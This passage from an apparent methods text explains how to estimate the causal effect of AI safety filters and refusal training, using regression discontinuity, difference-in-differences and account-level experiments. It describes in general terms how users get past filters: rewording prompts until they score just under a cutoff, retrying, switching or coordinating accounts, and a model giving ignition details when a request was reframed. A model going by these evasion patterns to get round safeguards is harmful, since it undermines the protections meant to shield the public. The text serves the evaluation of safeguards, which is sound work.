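Adjusting for more of the text is only a partial solution. The review *Text and Causal Inference* (2020) explains that this kind of adjustment assumes the confounders can be measured from the text. Keeping every word makes this assumption more plausible but weakens overlap, since long prompts rarely match word for word. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) proposes selecting only the words needed to remove confounding. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (2022) instead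 compresses the text into a summary that keeps the confounding information and drops enough of the rest to restore overlap. With refusals, either method could discard the word that made the model refuse.

An operator who can still run the same model with the same settings can do better by sending each logged prompt to the model 20 times and using the share of refusals as its propensity score. In the invented example, this would separate the instructions from the explanations without anyone having to identify the difference, because one group would get about 16 refusals out of 20 and the other about 2. Among prompts with the same true chance of refusal, whether a particular conversation was refused is unrelated to the wording or the user's intentions. However, 20 runs can't distinguish a prompt the model refuses 98 percent of the time from one it always refuses, for which there is no overlap.

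## Comment removal at a classifier threshold on Facebook

Many filters block a text when a classifier's score reaches a cutoff. Nearly identical texts can fall on opposite sides of the cutoff, so an analyst can compare them without a randomised experiment or a log of every possible confounder. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West used two such cutoffs to study how automated moderation on Facebook affects later rule-breaking (*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, 2022).

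Facebook's classifier gave each comment a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to break the rule against violence and incitement. If the score reached a lower cutoff, Facebook hid the comment, so readers could see it only by changing a setting. If the score reached a higher cutoff, Facebook deleted the comment and warned its author. Authors with a recent violation also lost the ability to post for a day.

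The data cover 412 million public comments in English by 1.3 million adult users in the United States, from June to August 2022. In each comment thread, the researchers found the first comment that scored within 0.05 of a cutoff and tracked the rest of the thread. They also found each user's first such comment and followed the user for 7 to 28 days. The treatment, D, is whether Facebook deleted (or hid) the comment near the cutoff. The outcomes are the number of later comments and the number of those that Facebook hid or deleted, which the researchers use to measure rule-breaking.

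### Comparing texts on either side of a cutoff

The method, called regression discontinuity, dates from a 1960 study of students who received a certificate of merit if their test scores were high enough. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) applies it to classifier scores on Wikipedia, and *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) applies it to the score at which X publishes a user's note on a post.

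The design needs a score for every unit and a known cutoff at which the treatment changes. If the cutoff is 0.5, prompts that score 0.499 and 0.501 should be about equally risky, even though prompts that score 0.1 and 0.9 differ in many ways. The continuity assumption is that the average outcome would change smoothly as the score passes the cutoff if we treated every prompt, and also if we treated none. Harm may rise with the score, as long as nothing other than the treatment makes it jump at the cutoff. Any jump in the average observed outcome is then the average effect of the treatment at that score. The method doesn't require overlap, because it extends the trend on each side by a tiny distance to the cutoff.

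In practice, few prompts score almost exactly at the cutoff, so the analyst must choose a bandwidth, the distance from the cutoff within which to use data. Suppose a filter acts on prompts that score 0.5 or more, and Y records whether a conversation produces any harmful output. Harm rises by 4 percentage points for every 0.1 of score, but drops by 3 points at the cutoff. If prompts are spread evenly over the scores, simply subtracting the average below the cutoff from the average above it gives:

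| Scores included | Harm above minus harm below | Standard error, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 to 0.70 | +5 points | 1 |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | +1 | 1.4 |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | −2.6 | 4.5 |

The widest comparison makes a useful filter look harmful, and the narrowest is nearly right but very noisy. Analysts therefore fit a separate line on each side of the cutoff and measure the gap between the lines there. Here the gap is −3 points at any bandwidth because the trend is straight. Real trends may curve, so analysts usually give more weight to prompts near the cutoff and use software to choose the bandwidth that best balances bias against noise.

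Even the bandwidth that best balances bias and variance leaves some bias in the estimated effect. Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik (2023), in *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications*, warn that an ordinary 95 percent confidence interval then contains the true effect only about 80 percent of the time. They recommend subtracting the estimated bias and widening the interval to allow for error in the bias estimate.

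### When crossing the cutoff doesn't settle the treatment

Facebook might still delete a comment below the deletion cutoff after users reported it, and other systems exempted some comments above the cutoff. Crossing the cutoff raised the chance of deletion but did not fully determine it, so this is a fuzzy regression discontinuity.

Comparing deleted with undeleted comments would bring confounding back, since something besides the score decided some of the cases. The solution is to use the cutoff as an instrument, which is a variable that changes the treatment and affects the outcome only through it. Let Z be 1 if the score reaches the cutoff. Then, for a filter,

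effect of blocking = jump in harm at the cutoff ÷ jump in blocking at the cutoff.

Suppose the filter blocks 20 percent of prompts just below the cutoff and 80 percent just above it, a rise of 60 points, and harm falls from 12 to 9 percent. The effect of blocking is −3 ÷ 0.60 = −5 points, because the whole fall in harm comes from the 60 percent of prompts whose treatment changed. The same reasoning applies to newly refused requests when reviewers saw a randomised score.

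This reasoning assumes that crossing the cutoff never prevents a block. The last two columns of the table show two mixtures of prompts that both match the blocking rates of 20 and 80 percent.

| Group | Just below the cutoff | Just above | No defiers | Some defiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always blocked | Blocked | Blocked | 20% | 10% |
| Compliers | Answered | Blocked | 60% | 70% |
| Defiers | Blocked | Answered | 0% | 10% |
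| Never blocked | Answered | Answered | 20% | 10% |

Suppose the last column is correct, and blocking lowers harm by 5 points among compliers and by 35 points among defiers. Crossing the cutoff then lowers overall harm by 3.5 points through the compliers and raises it by 3.5 points through the defiers. The estimated effect is zero, even though blocking reduces harm in both groups.

Statisticians also call the no-defiers assumption "monotonicity", so it can be confused with monotonicity in harm. *Counting Defiers* (2024) traces the no-defiers version to Imbens and Angrist (1994) and the version about outcomes to Manski (1997).

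A filter can satisfy either assumption and violate the other. For example, high scores might go to a human reviewer who releases some prompts that a keyword list would have blocked. Those prompts are defiers, even if blocking never causes harm.

Counts of blocks on each side of the cutoff do little to reveal defiers. *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (2025) explains that, for a sample from a large population, any counts produced by a mix of compliers and defiers could also come from a mix with only one of those groups. An operator can learn more by running logged prompts through the routing software with the cutoff moved and looking for prompts that are no longer blocked. If defiers appear only in one language, for example, the analyst can study that language separately. *Identification and Estimation in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs with Covariates* (2026) allows defiers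 as long as no compliers share their recorded features.

The ratio doesn't need monotonicity in harm, but for that reason it doesn't reveal the latent strata either. The −5 points are the induced share minus the prevented share among compliers. Splitting the harm by whether the filter blocked the prompt gives bounds:

| Share of all prompts | Just below the cutoff | Just above |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, with harm | 9% | 3% |
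| Blocked, with harm later in the conversation | 3% | 6% |

Without defiers, the harmful answers just above the cutoff all come from never-blocked prompts, which must also account for 3 percent just below it. Subtracting that 3 percent leaves 6 percent from compliers, so 6 ÷ 60, or 10 percent, of compliers lead to harm if answered. The same calculation in the second row shows that 5 percent of compliers lead to harm if blocked. By the bounds for a coin-flip log, blocking therefore prevents harm for 5 to 10 percent of compliers and induces it for 0 to 5 percent. If either subtraction gave a negative result, at least one of the assumptions would be false.

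The exclusion restriction can also fail. Cattaneo and colleagues reanalyse a South African programme that offered immediate HIV treatment to patients whose count of certain immune cells was below 350. Falling below 350 raised the share who started treatment by 21 points and the share who stayed in care by 14, so the estimated effect of starting treatment on staying in care is 67 points (95 percent interval 34 to 100). But a low count may also have prompted doctors to order extra tests, which alone could have brought patients back.

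### What deletion and hiding did

The table gives the estimated effects of deletion, with 95 percent intervals. Short threads have 20 or fewer comments before the comment in question.

| Group | Change in later rule-breaking comments | Change in all later comments |
|---|---|---|
| Short threads, everyone | −0.95 (−1.59 to −0.30) | −13.2 (−21.2 to −5.1) |
| Short threads, without the original author | −0.88 (−1.53 to −0.22) | −7.4 (−13.4 to −1.4) |
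| Longer threads, everyone | +2.27 (−3.02 to +7.56) | +43 (−83 to +169) |
| First-time offenders, 7 days | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −4.6 (−6.0 to −3.1) |
| First-time offenders, 28 days | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) | −2.0 (−10.1 to +6.1) |
| Repeat offenders, 7 days | −0.107 (−0.187 to −0.027) | −3.4 (−8.4 to +1.6) |
| Repeat offenders, 28 days | −0.277 (−0.483 to −0.072) | −9.8 (−42.0 to +22.3) |

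These effects are large relative to the averages just below the deletion cutoff, which were 1.5 subsequent rule-breaking comments per short thread and 0.23 per first-time offender in the following week. In short threads, deletion also reduced rule-breaking by other people. This is part of the effect if the unit is the thread, but it would be interference if the unit were the single comment.

Hiding comments had almost no effect on rule-breaking. Among first-time offenders, the estimated change over a week was +0.007 rule-breaking comments (−0.011 to +0.026), and the interval excludes a fall even a tenth as large as the one from deletion. Hiding might have a larger effect at a higher cutoff, and it still keeps most readers from seeing the comment.

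Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that deletion deterred users from breaking rules but didn't deter them from commenting in the longer run. However, we can't tell whether commenting recovered, because the interval around the 28-day estimate for first-time offenders includes a loss of 10 comments, more than twice the first-week estimate. In the first week, these users wrote about a third fewer comments and broke the rules about half as often, so much of the early improvement may come from their posting less.

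The measure of rule-breaking also depends on what Facebook caught, so users who learned to phrase threats in ways the classifier missed would seem to have reformed. Comments just below the deletion cutoff were already above the cutoff for hiding, so the study doesn't compare deletion with doing nothing. The researchers think this may have led them to understate the effect of deletion.

Several checks support the design. When the researchers repeated the analysis on behaviour before the comment, which moderation can't have affected, none of the 48 estimates was significant. Modest changes to the bandwidth made little difference. But the published intervals are centred on the estimates, which suggests that they omit the bias correction Cattaneo and colleagues recommend and may be too narrow.

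### A language-model filter with a cutoff

The same design suits a filter like the gate in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, which blocks prompts that score 0.5 or more. An operator who stores blocked drafts can check the immediate output by reading them, so the design is more useful for measuring harm later in the conversation, or for input filters that leave no draft to read. At the 0.9 cutoff in the two-layer version of the Jev gate, the design compares blocking a prompt with reviewing the model's response, much as the Facebook study compared deleting comments with hiding them.

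The log should keep the exact score that the filter used. If the vendor updates the classifier and the operator rescores old prompts, some will move across the cutoff and blur the jump in outcomes there. Measurement error in the score is common. *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?* (2021) found that 23 percent of the regression discontinuity papers it surveyed in leading economics journals used a score measured with error.

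When two safeguards share a cutoff on the same score, the jump in harm at that cutoff reflects both. If one filter blocks the prompt at 0.5 and another safeguard adds cautionary instructions for the rest of the conversation, the ratio would wrongly include the effect of the instructions in the effect of blocking. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) explains that the assumptions fail if any important variable other than the assignment changes abruptly at the cutoff. Moving one of the two cutoffs to 0.55 would separate the effects.

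A filter may instead use several classifiers and block a prompt if any score reaches 0.5. The analyst can then use the highest score, because every score exists before the filter acts. The resulting estimate averages the effects at the different classifiers' cutoffs.

### Users who reword their prompts

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues thought people were unlikely to reword Facebook comments until they scored just below a cutoff, because commenters don't know the score in advance. This is more likely with a chatbot, because a user can try again immediately after a block.

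People can influence their scores without invalidating the design. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto (2026), in *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs*, explain that the problem arises when people control their scores precisely. A user whose rewording lowers a score from 0.55 to 0.20 does little damage to the comparison, because the new score is far from the cutoff. The damage comes from users who make small changes until a prompt just passes.

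Suppose a filter blocks prompts that score above 0.50, and that 1,000 prompts score between 0.49 and 0.50 and another 1,000 between 0.50 and 0.51. Ten percent of the prompts in the lower group lead to harm. If 300 of the blocked users then reword their prompts so that they score in the lower group, and 40 percent of the reworded prompts lead to harm, the harm rate just below the cutoff rises from 10 to 17 percent. This makes the filter look more effective than it is.

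A density test checks for such a pile-up by testing whether the number of prompts jumps at the cutoff. Here, 1,300 prompts fall below the cutoff and 1,000 above, a gap that would almost never occur if each prompt were equally likely to land on either side. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) describes this simple count as a useful complement to the standard test, which McCrary proposed in 2008. The test should compare prompts above and below the cutoff, not blocked and unblocked ones. On Facebook, McCrary's test showed no significant jump.

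The design can be invalid even if the density is smooth, because a real jump can go undetected in a small sample and movements in opposite directions can cancel out. Using only each user's first prompt excludes prompts reworded after an earlier attempt in the log, but not prompts worded by people who learned where the cutoff is from earlier accounts or from other users.

Analysts can use the highest message score in a long conversation to tell correctly whether the filter ever had reason to block, but that score can itself depend on an earlier block. Suppose a user's first message scores just above the cutoff of 0.5 and the filter blocks it. The user had planned to send a message scoring 0.8 next but sends a milder one instead, so the conversation's highest score stays just above 0.5. Without the block, it would have been 0.8. Conversations just above the cutoff therefore include some riskier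 users who have no counterparts just below it.

*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) analyses the same problem in hospital alerts. In one example, a treatment that lowers risk by 4 points appears to raise it by 1. The score density is smooth because treatment raises later scores for half the patients and lowers them for the rest. A narrower bandwidth doesn't remove the error. Using the first score instead of the maximum recovers the true effect if early and late treatment work equally well.

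### Random drafts scored before blocking

An output filter's score depends partly on chance, since the same prompt might get a draft that scores 0.48 in one run and 0.52 in another. Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, use this kind of variation by treating the score as a noisy measurement of something stable, such as a patient's true cell count, and weighting the cases on each side of the cutoff so that the stable part matches. In the South African data, the estimated effect of eligibility for immediate treatment on retention was an increase of 11 points (1 to 21) with their method, compared with 16 (8 to 25) when estimated from fitted lines.

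An operator could measure the noise by sampling several drafts for each prompt. But the method requires noise that is unrelated to the potential outcomes, such as the error in a blood test, which doesn't change the patient's health. A draft that scores higher than usual for its prompt is probably more harmful than usual, so the noise is related to Y(0). Ordinary regression discontinuity can still work, because drafts that score 0.499 and 0.501 should be about equally harmful.

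Randomly varying the cutoff, as suggested earlier for reviewers' missing outcomes, would create suitable noise. If the cutoff were drawn uniformly between 0.45 and 0.55, a draft that scores 0.52 would have a 70 percent chance of being blocked, whatever its content.

### Borderline prompts only

The estimate applies only to prompts near the cutoff, and in the fuzzy version only to the compliers among them. AdvBench prompts have an average Jev score of 0.98, so most are far from a cutoff of 0.5. A filter could have a small effect on borderline requests and still prevent a great deal of harm from blatant ones.

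Borderline prompts are the right ones to study if the operator is considering a small change to the cutoff. *Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (2025) interprets the estimate this way. If 1,000 prompts a day score between 0.49 and 0.50, and the jumps are 60 and 3 percentage points as in the earlier example, lowering the cutoff to 0.49 would add about 600 blocks a day and prevent about 30 harmful conversations.

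The analyst needs another assumption to draw conclusions about higher scores. *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) considers the assumption that the average outcome without treatment never falls as the score rises. Suppose a filter blocks every prompt scoring 0.5 or higher, 10 percent of prompts just below the cutoff lead to harm, and 4 percent of blocked prompts at 0.9 still do. Under this assumption, at least 10 percent of the prompts at 0.9 would have led to harm without the filter, so blocking lowers harm there by between 6 and 96 percentage points. The operator can check whether harm rises with the score below the cutoff, but not above it, because the filter blocks every prompt there.

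The design also misses any effect the filter has on people on both sides of the cutoff. Imai, Nishida and Okamoto illustrate this with an experiment in Malawi that offered some students a cash award if they scored in the top 15 percent on an exam. Comparing students near the cutoff suggested that receiving the award improved later test scores. But offering the award lowered scores by more than twice as much, possibly because the target discouraged students. Similarly, a filter might deter some people from asking for dangerous information or lead others to disguise every request, and a comparison at the cutoff would detect neither effect.

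## Reddit's mass ban and users who change their behaviour

Comparing users before and after a safeguard starts can sometimes show how it changes behaviour across a whole platform, which a comparison at a cutoff can't do. In June 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 communities (subreddits) for persistent hate speech and toxicity. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, studied how members of those communities behaved afterwards.

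The researchers found 16,828 regular members of the 15 most popular banned subreddits, people who had commented there every month from December 2019 to March 2020. The ban closed these subreddits, so the study compares what the members wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after it. About 17,000 comparison users came from r/askreddit, r/worldnews and r/politics, three large subreddits that discussed similar topics and stayed open. A classifier called Detoxify gave each comment a toxicity score from 0 to 1.

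Of the 16,540 members who had posted elsewhere before the ban, 2,577 (15.6 percent) posted nothing in the seven months after it, compared with 1.8 percent of comparison users. Cima and colleagues estimate that the ban lowered average toxicity among those who stayed by 4.1 percent. But about 5 percent of them became much more toxic.

### Four averages

The estimate for those who stayed comes from a method called difference-in-differences, which needs only four averages:

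| Average toxicity | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of banned subreddits | 0.147 | 0.141 | −0.006 |
| Comparison users | 0.120 | 0.119 | −0.001 |

The members were already more toxic than the comparison group before the ban, so comparing the groups only afterwards would be misleading. Comparing the members before and after the ban would mix its effect with the effects of anything else that changed on Reddit in 2020. Difference-in-differences subtracts the comparison group's change from the members' change, which gives −0.006 − (−0.001) = −0.005. Cima and colleagues report −0.006, or 4.1 percent of 0.147, and rounding in the four averages could explain the difference.

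The method assumes parallel trends: without the ban, the average toxicity of both groups would have changed by the same amount. The members' average would then have been 0.147 − 0.001 = 0.146. It was actually 0.141, so the ban's effect is 0.141 − 0.146 = −0.005. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, explain that the groups may differ in their level of toxicity but not in whatever drives its trend. This assumption is weaker than unconfoundedness in one respect, because a hidden difference between the groups does not bias the estimate if it stays constant.

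Cima and colleagues compared the two groups' monthly toxicity before the ban and concluded that the trends were parallel. Roth and colleagues warn that such checks often fail to detect real differences in trend, so passing one is weak evidence. Cima and colleagues also acknowledge that the George Floyd protests and the pandemic could have affected the two groups differently.

A second assumption is that the treatment has no effect before it starts. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, advise dating a treatment from its announcement if people react to the announcement. On Reddit, some banned subreddits had gone quiet or disappeared weeks before the official date of the ban. If their members had already changed their behaviour by then, the "before" average includes part of the ban's effect and the estimate is too small.

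The estimate also leaves out everyone who quit. Those members had been more toxic than the rest (0.167 against 0.147), but that difference alone doesn't explain the fall, because the study follows the same people before and after the ban. However, the ban influenced who stayed. If the members who were growing angrier were also the ones who left, those who remained might have calmed down even without the ban. Ideally, we would compare members who would have stayed with or without a ban, but they are a latent stratum, which means nobody can identify them.

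Results for single subreddits are harder to accept. For r/consumeproduct, the reported effect is a significant fall of 0.009, yet its members' average rose from 0.158 to 0.160, and the formula gives a rise of about 0.003. For r/the_donald, the reported effect is −0.005, but the average stayed at 0.145. Rounding can't explain these gaps, so even the small overall reduction deserves some caution.

### Comments or percentages?

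Whether trends are parallel can depend on the scale. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) explains that the assumption may hold for an outcome but not for its logarithm, or the other way round. The Reddit data provide a good example, because the comparison users posted about twice as much as the members:

| Comments per user elsewhere on Reddit | Before | After | Change | Percentage change |
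|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of banned subreddits | 498 | 338 | −160 | −32% |
| Comparison users | 1,091 | 790 | −301 | −28% |

If both groups would have lost the same number of comments without the ban, the ban raised activity by 141 comments per member. If they would have lost the same percentage, the ban lowered activity by 6 percent. We can't determine from the four averages which assumption is right. The toxicity result depends less on this choice because the comparison group's toxicity barely changed in absolute or percentage terms.

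The same problem can easily arise with harmful outputs, since a company will usually launch a filter where harm is most common.

### A filter with a launch date

Suppose a company switches on a filter in its consumer app on 1 March but not in its business product. The table shows harmful conversations per 10,000:

| | February | March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 30 | 18 | −12 |
| Business product | 20 | 16 | −4 |

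If the trends are parallel, the app would have had 26 harmful conversations per 10,000 in March without the filter, so the average effect is −8 per 10,000. Applying the bounds from the coin-flip log to the rates of 26 and 18 shows that the filter prevented harm in 8 to 26 conversations per 10,000, and only monotonicity would justify choosing 8.

The operator can also relax the parallel-trends assumption. Roth and colleagues describe methods that assume the trends diverged no more after the launch than they ever did before it. If the gap between the two products had never moved by more than 3 per 10,000 from one month to the next, the average effect would lie between −5 and −11 per 10,000.

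If the app got a model update on the same day as the filter and the business product didn't, the data can't separate the update's effect from the filter's. If both products got the update, its effect cancels out only if it changed the rate of harmful conversations by the same absolute amount in each. An update that cut harmful conversations by 30 percent in both would remove 9 per 10,000 from the app and 6 per 10,000 from the business product, so a filter that did nothing would appear to prevent 3 per 10,000.

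Companies have good reasons to launch safeguards and models together. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections, for a new model release. An operator who wants to measure a filter should launch it at least a few weeks before or after any model update, or rerun logged prompts on both models. Unannounced model updates are also a risk, which Kireyev avoided in the WildChat data by limiting each sample to one dated model version.

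If the filter reaches every product at once, there is no comparison group. A rollout country by country provides one, and the countries don't need to have the same level of harm. The analyst should compare each new country with those still waiting for the filter, not with those that already have it. Suppose a new country's filter lowers harm by 3 per 10,000 in one month, while harm in an early country falls by 5 per 10,000 because its filter is still becoming more effective. Using the early country as the comparison gives −3 − (−5) = +2, so a filter that reduces harm in both countries appears to increase it. Roth and colleagues show that standard regressions can include such comparisons without the analyst noticing.

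### Ten users who want a harmful answer

Difference-in-differences also assumes no interference. Cima and colleagues consider this reasonable because their two groups have no users in common. But members of a banned subreddit could have moved into r/politics and started arguments there. If the comparison users became more hostile in response, the study would overstate how much the ban reduced toxicity.

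With a filter, interference can occur between prompts from the same person. In an invented example, ten users each want the same kind of harmful answer. With the filter off, they all get it from their first prompt and leave.

| Users | First prompt with the filter on | What happens next | Harmful answer in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Answered | They leave | Yes |
| 3–5 | Blocked | The second wording works | Yes |
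| 6–8 | Blocked | The second wording fails, the third works | Yes |
| 9–10 | Blocked | They give up | No |

With the filter on, these users send 19 prompts, of which the filter blocks 11 and the model gives harmful answers to 8. The estimated effect depends on what we count:

| Unit | Harm rate, filter off | Harm rate, filter on | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | −80 points |
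| Any prompt | 10 of 10 | 8 of 19 | −58 points |
| User | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | −20 points |

The problem is clearest for users 6 to 8. Each gets the answer two prompts after the first block, but a prompt-level analysis still counts that block as a prevented harm. Most users in Kireyev's logs were less persistent than these three, but the few who want dangerous information badly enough to misuse it may well be more persistent.

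The prompt is a suitable unit of analysis for judging how well the filter recognises dangerous text, but the user is a better unit for estimating how many people the filter keeps from getting that text.

Flipping a coin for every prompt doesn't help with the second question, because blocked users may find the filter off when they try again. In the example, users 9 and 10 each have an even chance of an unfiltered first prompt, so nine of the ten users get the answer on average. Eight would get it if the filter were always on and ten if it were always off, but neither situation occurs in the experiment.

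### Randomising by account

The operator can instead randomly assign each account to have the filter on or off for the whole experiment. A user who rewords a prompt then stays in the same condition, even when retrying in a new chat. Adjusting the standard errors for repeated users is not a substitute because, as Kireyev points out, it does not reduce the interference.

An account does not always correspond to one person, though. *Counterfactual-based Incrementality Measurement in a Digital Ad-Buying Platform* (2017) discusses the same problem in advertising, where one consumer may have several browser and device identifiers. Experimenters can also cause the problem by accident. In the online shopping experiment in *Do Price Ranges Increase Click-throughs?* (2016), a software bug made visitors' cookies expire and reassigned their treatment every 90 hours. Visitors whose treatment had changed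 accounted for 22 percent of the traffic.

Suppose users 9 and 10 each have a second account, which a separate coin flip assigns to be filtered or unfiltered, and they switch to it after a block. Half the time the second account is unfiltered and they get their answer. An analyst who can link the accounts will estimate an effect of −10 points instead of −20. Without that link, the analyst will see a block on a filtered account and a harmful answer on an unfiltered one, which makes the filter look more effective than it is.

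Coordinated accounts cause a worse error. Say a group runs ten accounts, and the filter lowers each account's chance of getting a harmful answer from 100 to 10 percent. The group needs only one account to succeed, and if the accounts succeed or fail independently, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent. The filter therefore lowers the chance of success by 90 percentage points for each account but by only 35 for the group. An operator who can identify linked accounts, for example by a shared payment card, should put them all in the same condition. Identity checks make linked accounts easier to find, but people who plan to misuse a model will try to keep their accounts unlinked.

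Users can also take their request to another company's model. In the log, they would look like users who gave up, just as Reddit's data show only that 15.6 percent of the members stopped posting. Cima and colleagues think many of them probably moved to other platforms, and cite earlier research in which people who moved after a ban posted less, though some became more toxic. Randomisation can't solve this, because the operator doesn't observe what happens elsewhere. The log is consistent with an effect of zero on what the ten users obtain, if users 9 and 10 both get the answer from a rival model, and with an effect of −20 points, if neither does.

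### A block that leads to more harm

An output filter that replaces finished drafts can't make any output harmful, but it can change which prompts users send next, and so which drafts the model writes. For example, a user might ask a borderline question and get a vague, harmless answer, after which they would have left. If the filter blocks that answer by mistake, the annoyed user might send six more prompts, three of which produce harmful answers that the filter misses. Monotonicity holds for each of the seven outputs, but the user's number of harmful outputs rises from zero to three.

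An experiment randomised by account can reveal such users even when the average improves. Suppose each condition has 1,000 users:

| Harmful outputs per user | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 users | 950 users |
| 1 | 100 users | 30 users |
| 3 | 0 users | 20 users |
| Total harmful outputs | 100 | 90 |

The filter lowers total harmful outputs by 10 percent. But 2 percent of users had three harmful outputs with the filter on, and none did with it off. Unless this difference is due to chance, the filter increased harmful outputs for at least 2 percent of users. The log doesn't show which users would have had fewer harmful outputs without the filter, since anyone with three might have had none or one.

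The Great Ban may have had an effect of this kind. Toxicity rose by more than 0.1 for 5 percent of the members who stayed. Cima and colleagues call this an increase of over 70 percent, but they are comparing 0.1 with the group's average, not with each person's earlier score. The standard deviation of scores also rose more among members (from 0.083 to 0.101) than among comparison users (from 0.067 to 0.073).

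However, some people would have become more toxic even without the ban, so a change over time isn't necessarily its effect. Changes of more than 0.25 in either direction occurred in 0.13 to 0.22 percent of users in the comparison subreddits, but in almost 6 percent of users in one banned subreddit. Part of this difference could be noise, because members of the banned subreddits posted fewer comments, and an average of fewer comments fluctuates more. Cima and colleagues found the same pattern among users with steady, substantial activity, which makes noise a less likely explanation. We think the ban probably made some people more toxic, but the 5 percent figure doesn't measure how many.

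Their increased toxicity may have had limited consequences. Only 16 percent of users became both more toxic and more active, while 38 percent became less toxic and less active. An operator should likewise measure both the number and the share of harmful outputs per user, because a user whose only output is harmful has a share of 100 percent.

### Harmful outputs and harm in the world

Even a correct count of the users who get a harmful answer doesn't measure injuries, thefts or deaths. Most people who ask how to make a poison never poison anyone, and someone who intends to may find the method in a library. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety tests should measure how much a model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They divide the performance of people with the model by that of people without it. Suppose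 2 percent of volunteers complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous task using web search, 6 percent with an unfiltered model and 3 percent with a filtered one. The filter lowers the ratio from 3 to 1.5 and removes three of the four percentage points that the model added. A stand-in task may be a poor guide to the real one, which researchers can't ethically test.

Clymer and colleagues connect safeguards to real harm with an "uplift model" that treats safeguards as a delay. The model is part of a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Experts estimate how many novices attempt a particular large-scale harm each year, how long they are willing to spend, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much damage a success causes. Testers then measure how long it takes to get around the safeguards, and the model adds this delay to each attempt. Suppose an attempt requires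 100 answers, which take 20 days to get without safeguards and 60 days with them, and one in ten people who get them all succeeds. If half of those who try will spend 20 days but only a tenth will spend 60, the safeguards lower the success rate from 5 to 1 percent, even though anyone patient enough still gets every answer. If 0.5 percent would succeed without the assistant, its remaining uplift is 0.5 percentage points. The model assumes that attempts are independent and that safeguards don't change what people ask for, so it leaves out coordinated groups and users who change their plans after a block. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false and recommend cautious estimates to compensate.

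The effect of rival models depends on what people could do without this assistant. If 4 percent of attempts would succeed with a freely available rival, the safeguards can lower the success rate from 5 percent to no less than 4 percent, because anyone they turn away can use the rival instead. The operator's own log would look the same whether or not the rival existed.

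## Comparing helpfulness only among safe answers

Safeguards can also make a model less useful. Developers often measure this loss by rating the helpfulness of only the safe answers. But if a new safeguard changes which answers are safe, the ratings with and without it cover different prompts.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, use such a measure to compare two ways of training OpenAI's models. Refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or decline. OpenAI's o3, which had this training, gave full technical details for igniting fireworks from a distance when the request sounded like an engineering problem. It refused the same request when the wording sounded more malicious.

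Safe-completion training focuses on the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each answer:

reward = helpfulness × safety,

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is, while a refusal can earn something if it explains itself and points to a useful alternative.

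The researchers tested two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair both resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. The production pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in many other ways. Each model answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT four times. A grading model labelled every answer safe or unsafe and scored the safe ones from 1 (no value, such as a bare refusal) to 4 (a full answer). The average of these scores is "helpfulness given safe output".

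In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point on malicious ones, where warnings and alternatives replaced bare refusals. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful for all three kinds of prompt.

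Human reviewers also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they judged 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe and 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30 percent, with the rest tied.

### Truncation by death

Statisticians call the problem with "helpfulness given safe output" truncation by death, after medical trials in which some patients die before doctors can measure the outcome. *A First Course in Causal Inference* illustrates it with a trial of two ventilator settings for patients with lung injuries, where the outcome was whether a patient could breathe unaided by day 28. About 75 percent of patients survived with the first setting and 65 percent with the second. The additional survivors with the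 first setting may have been sicker than the others, so comparing survivors could mislead even though doctors had assigned the settings at random.

*Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes truncation from censoring, in which the outcome exists but nobody recorded it. Unsafe answers are a borderline case because a reviewer could rate how well bomb-making instructions serve the person who asked for them. Yuan and colleagues chose not to count such help.

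The usual remedy is to look only at people who would survive under either treatment. Chen, Cui and Yang (2024), in *A unified framework for bounding causal effects on the always-survivor*, sort patients into four strata by whether they would survive with and without treatment. We can sort prompts the same way. In this section, Z is 1 if the safe-completion model answered the prompt and 0 if the refusal-trained model did.

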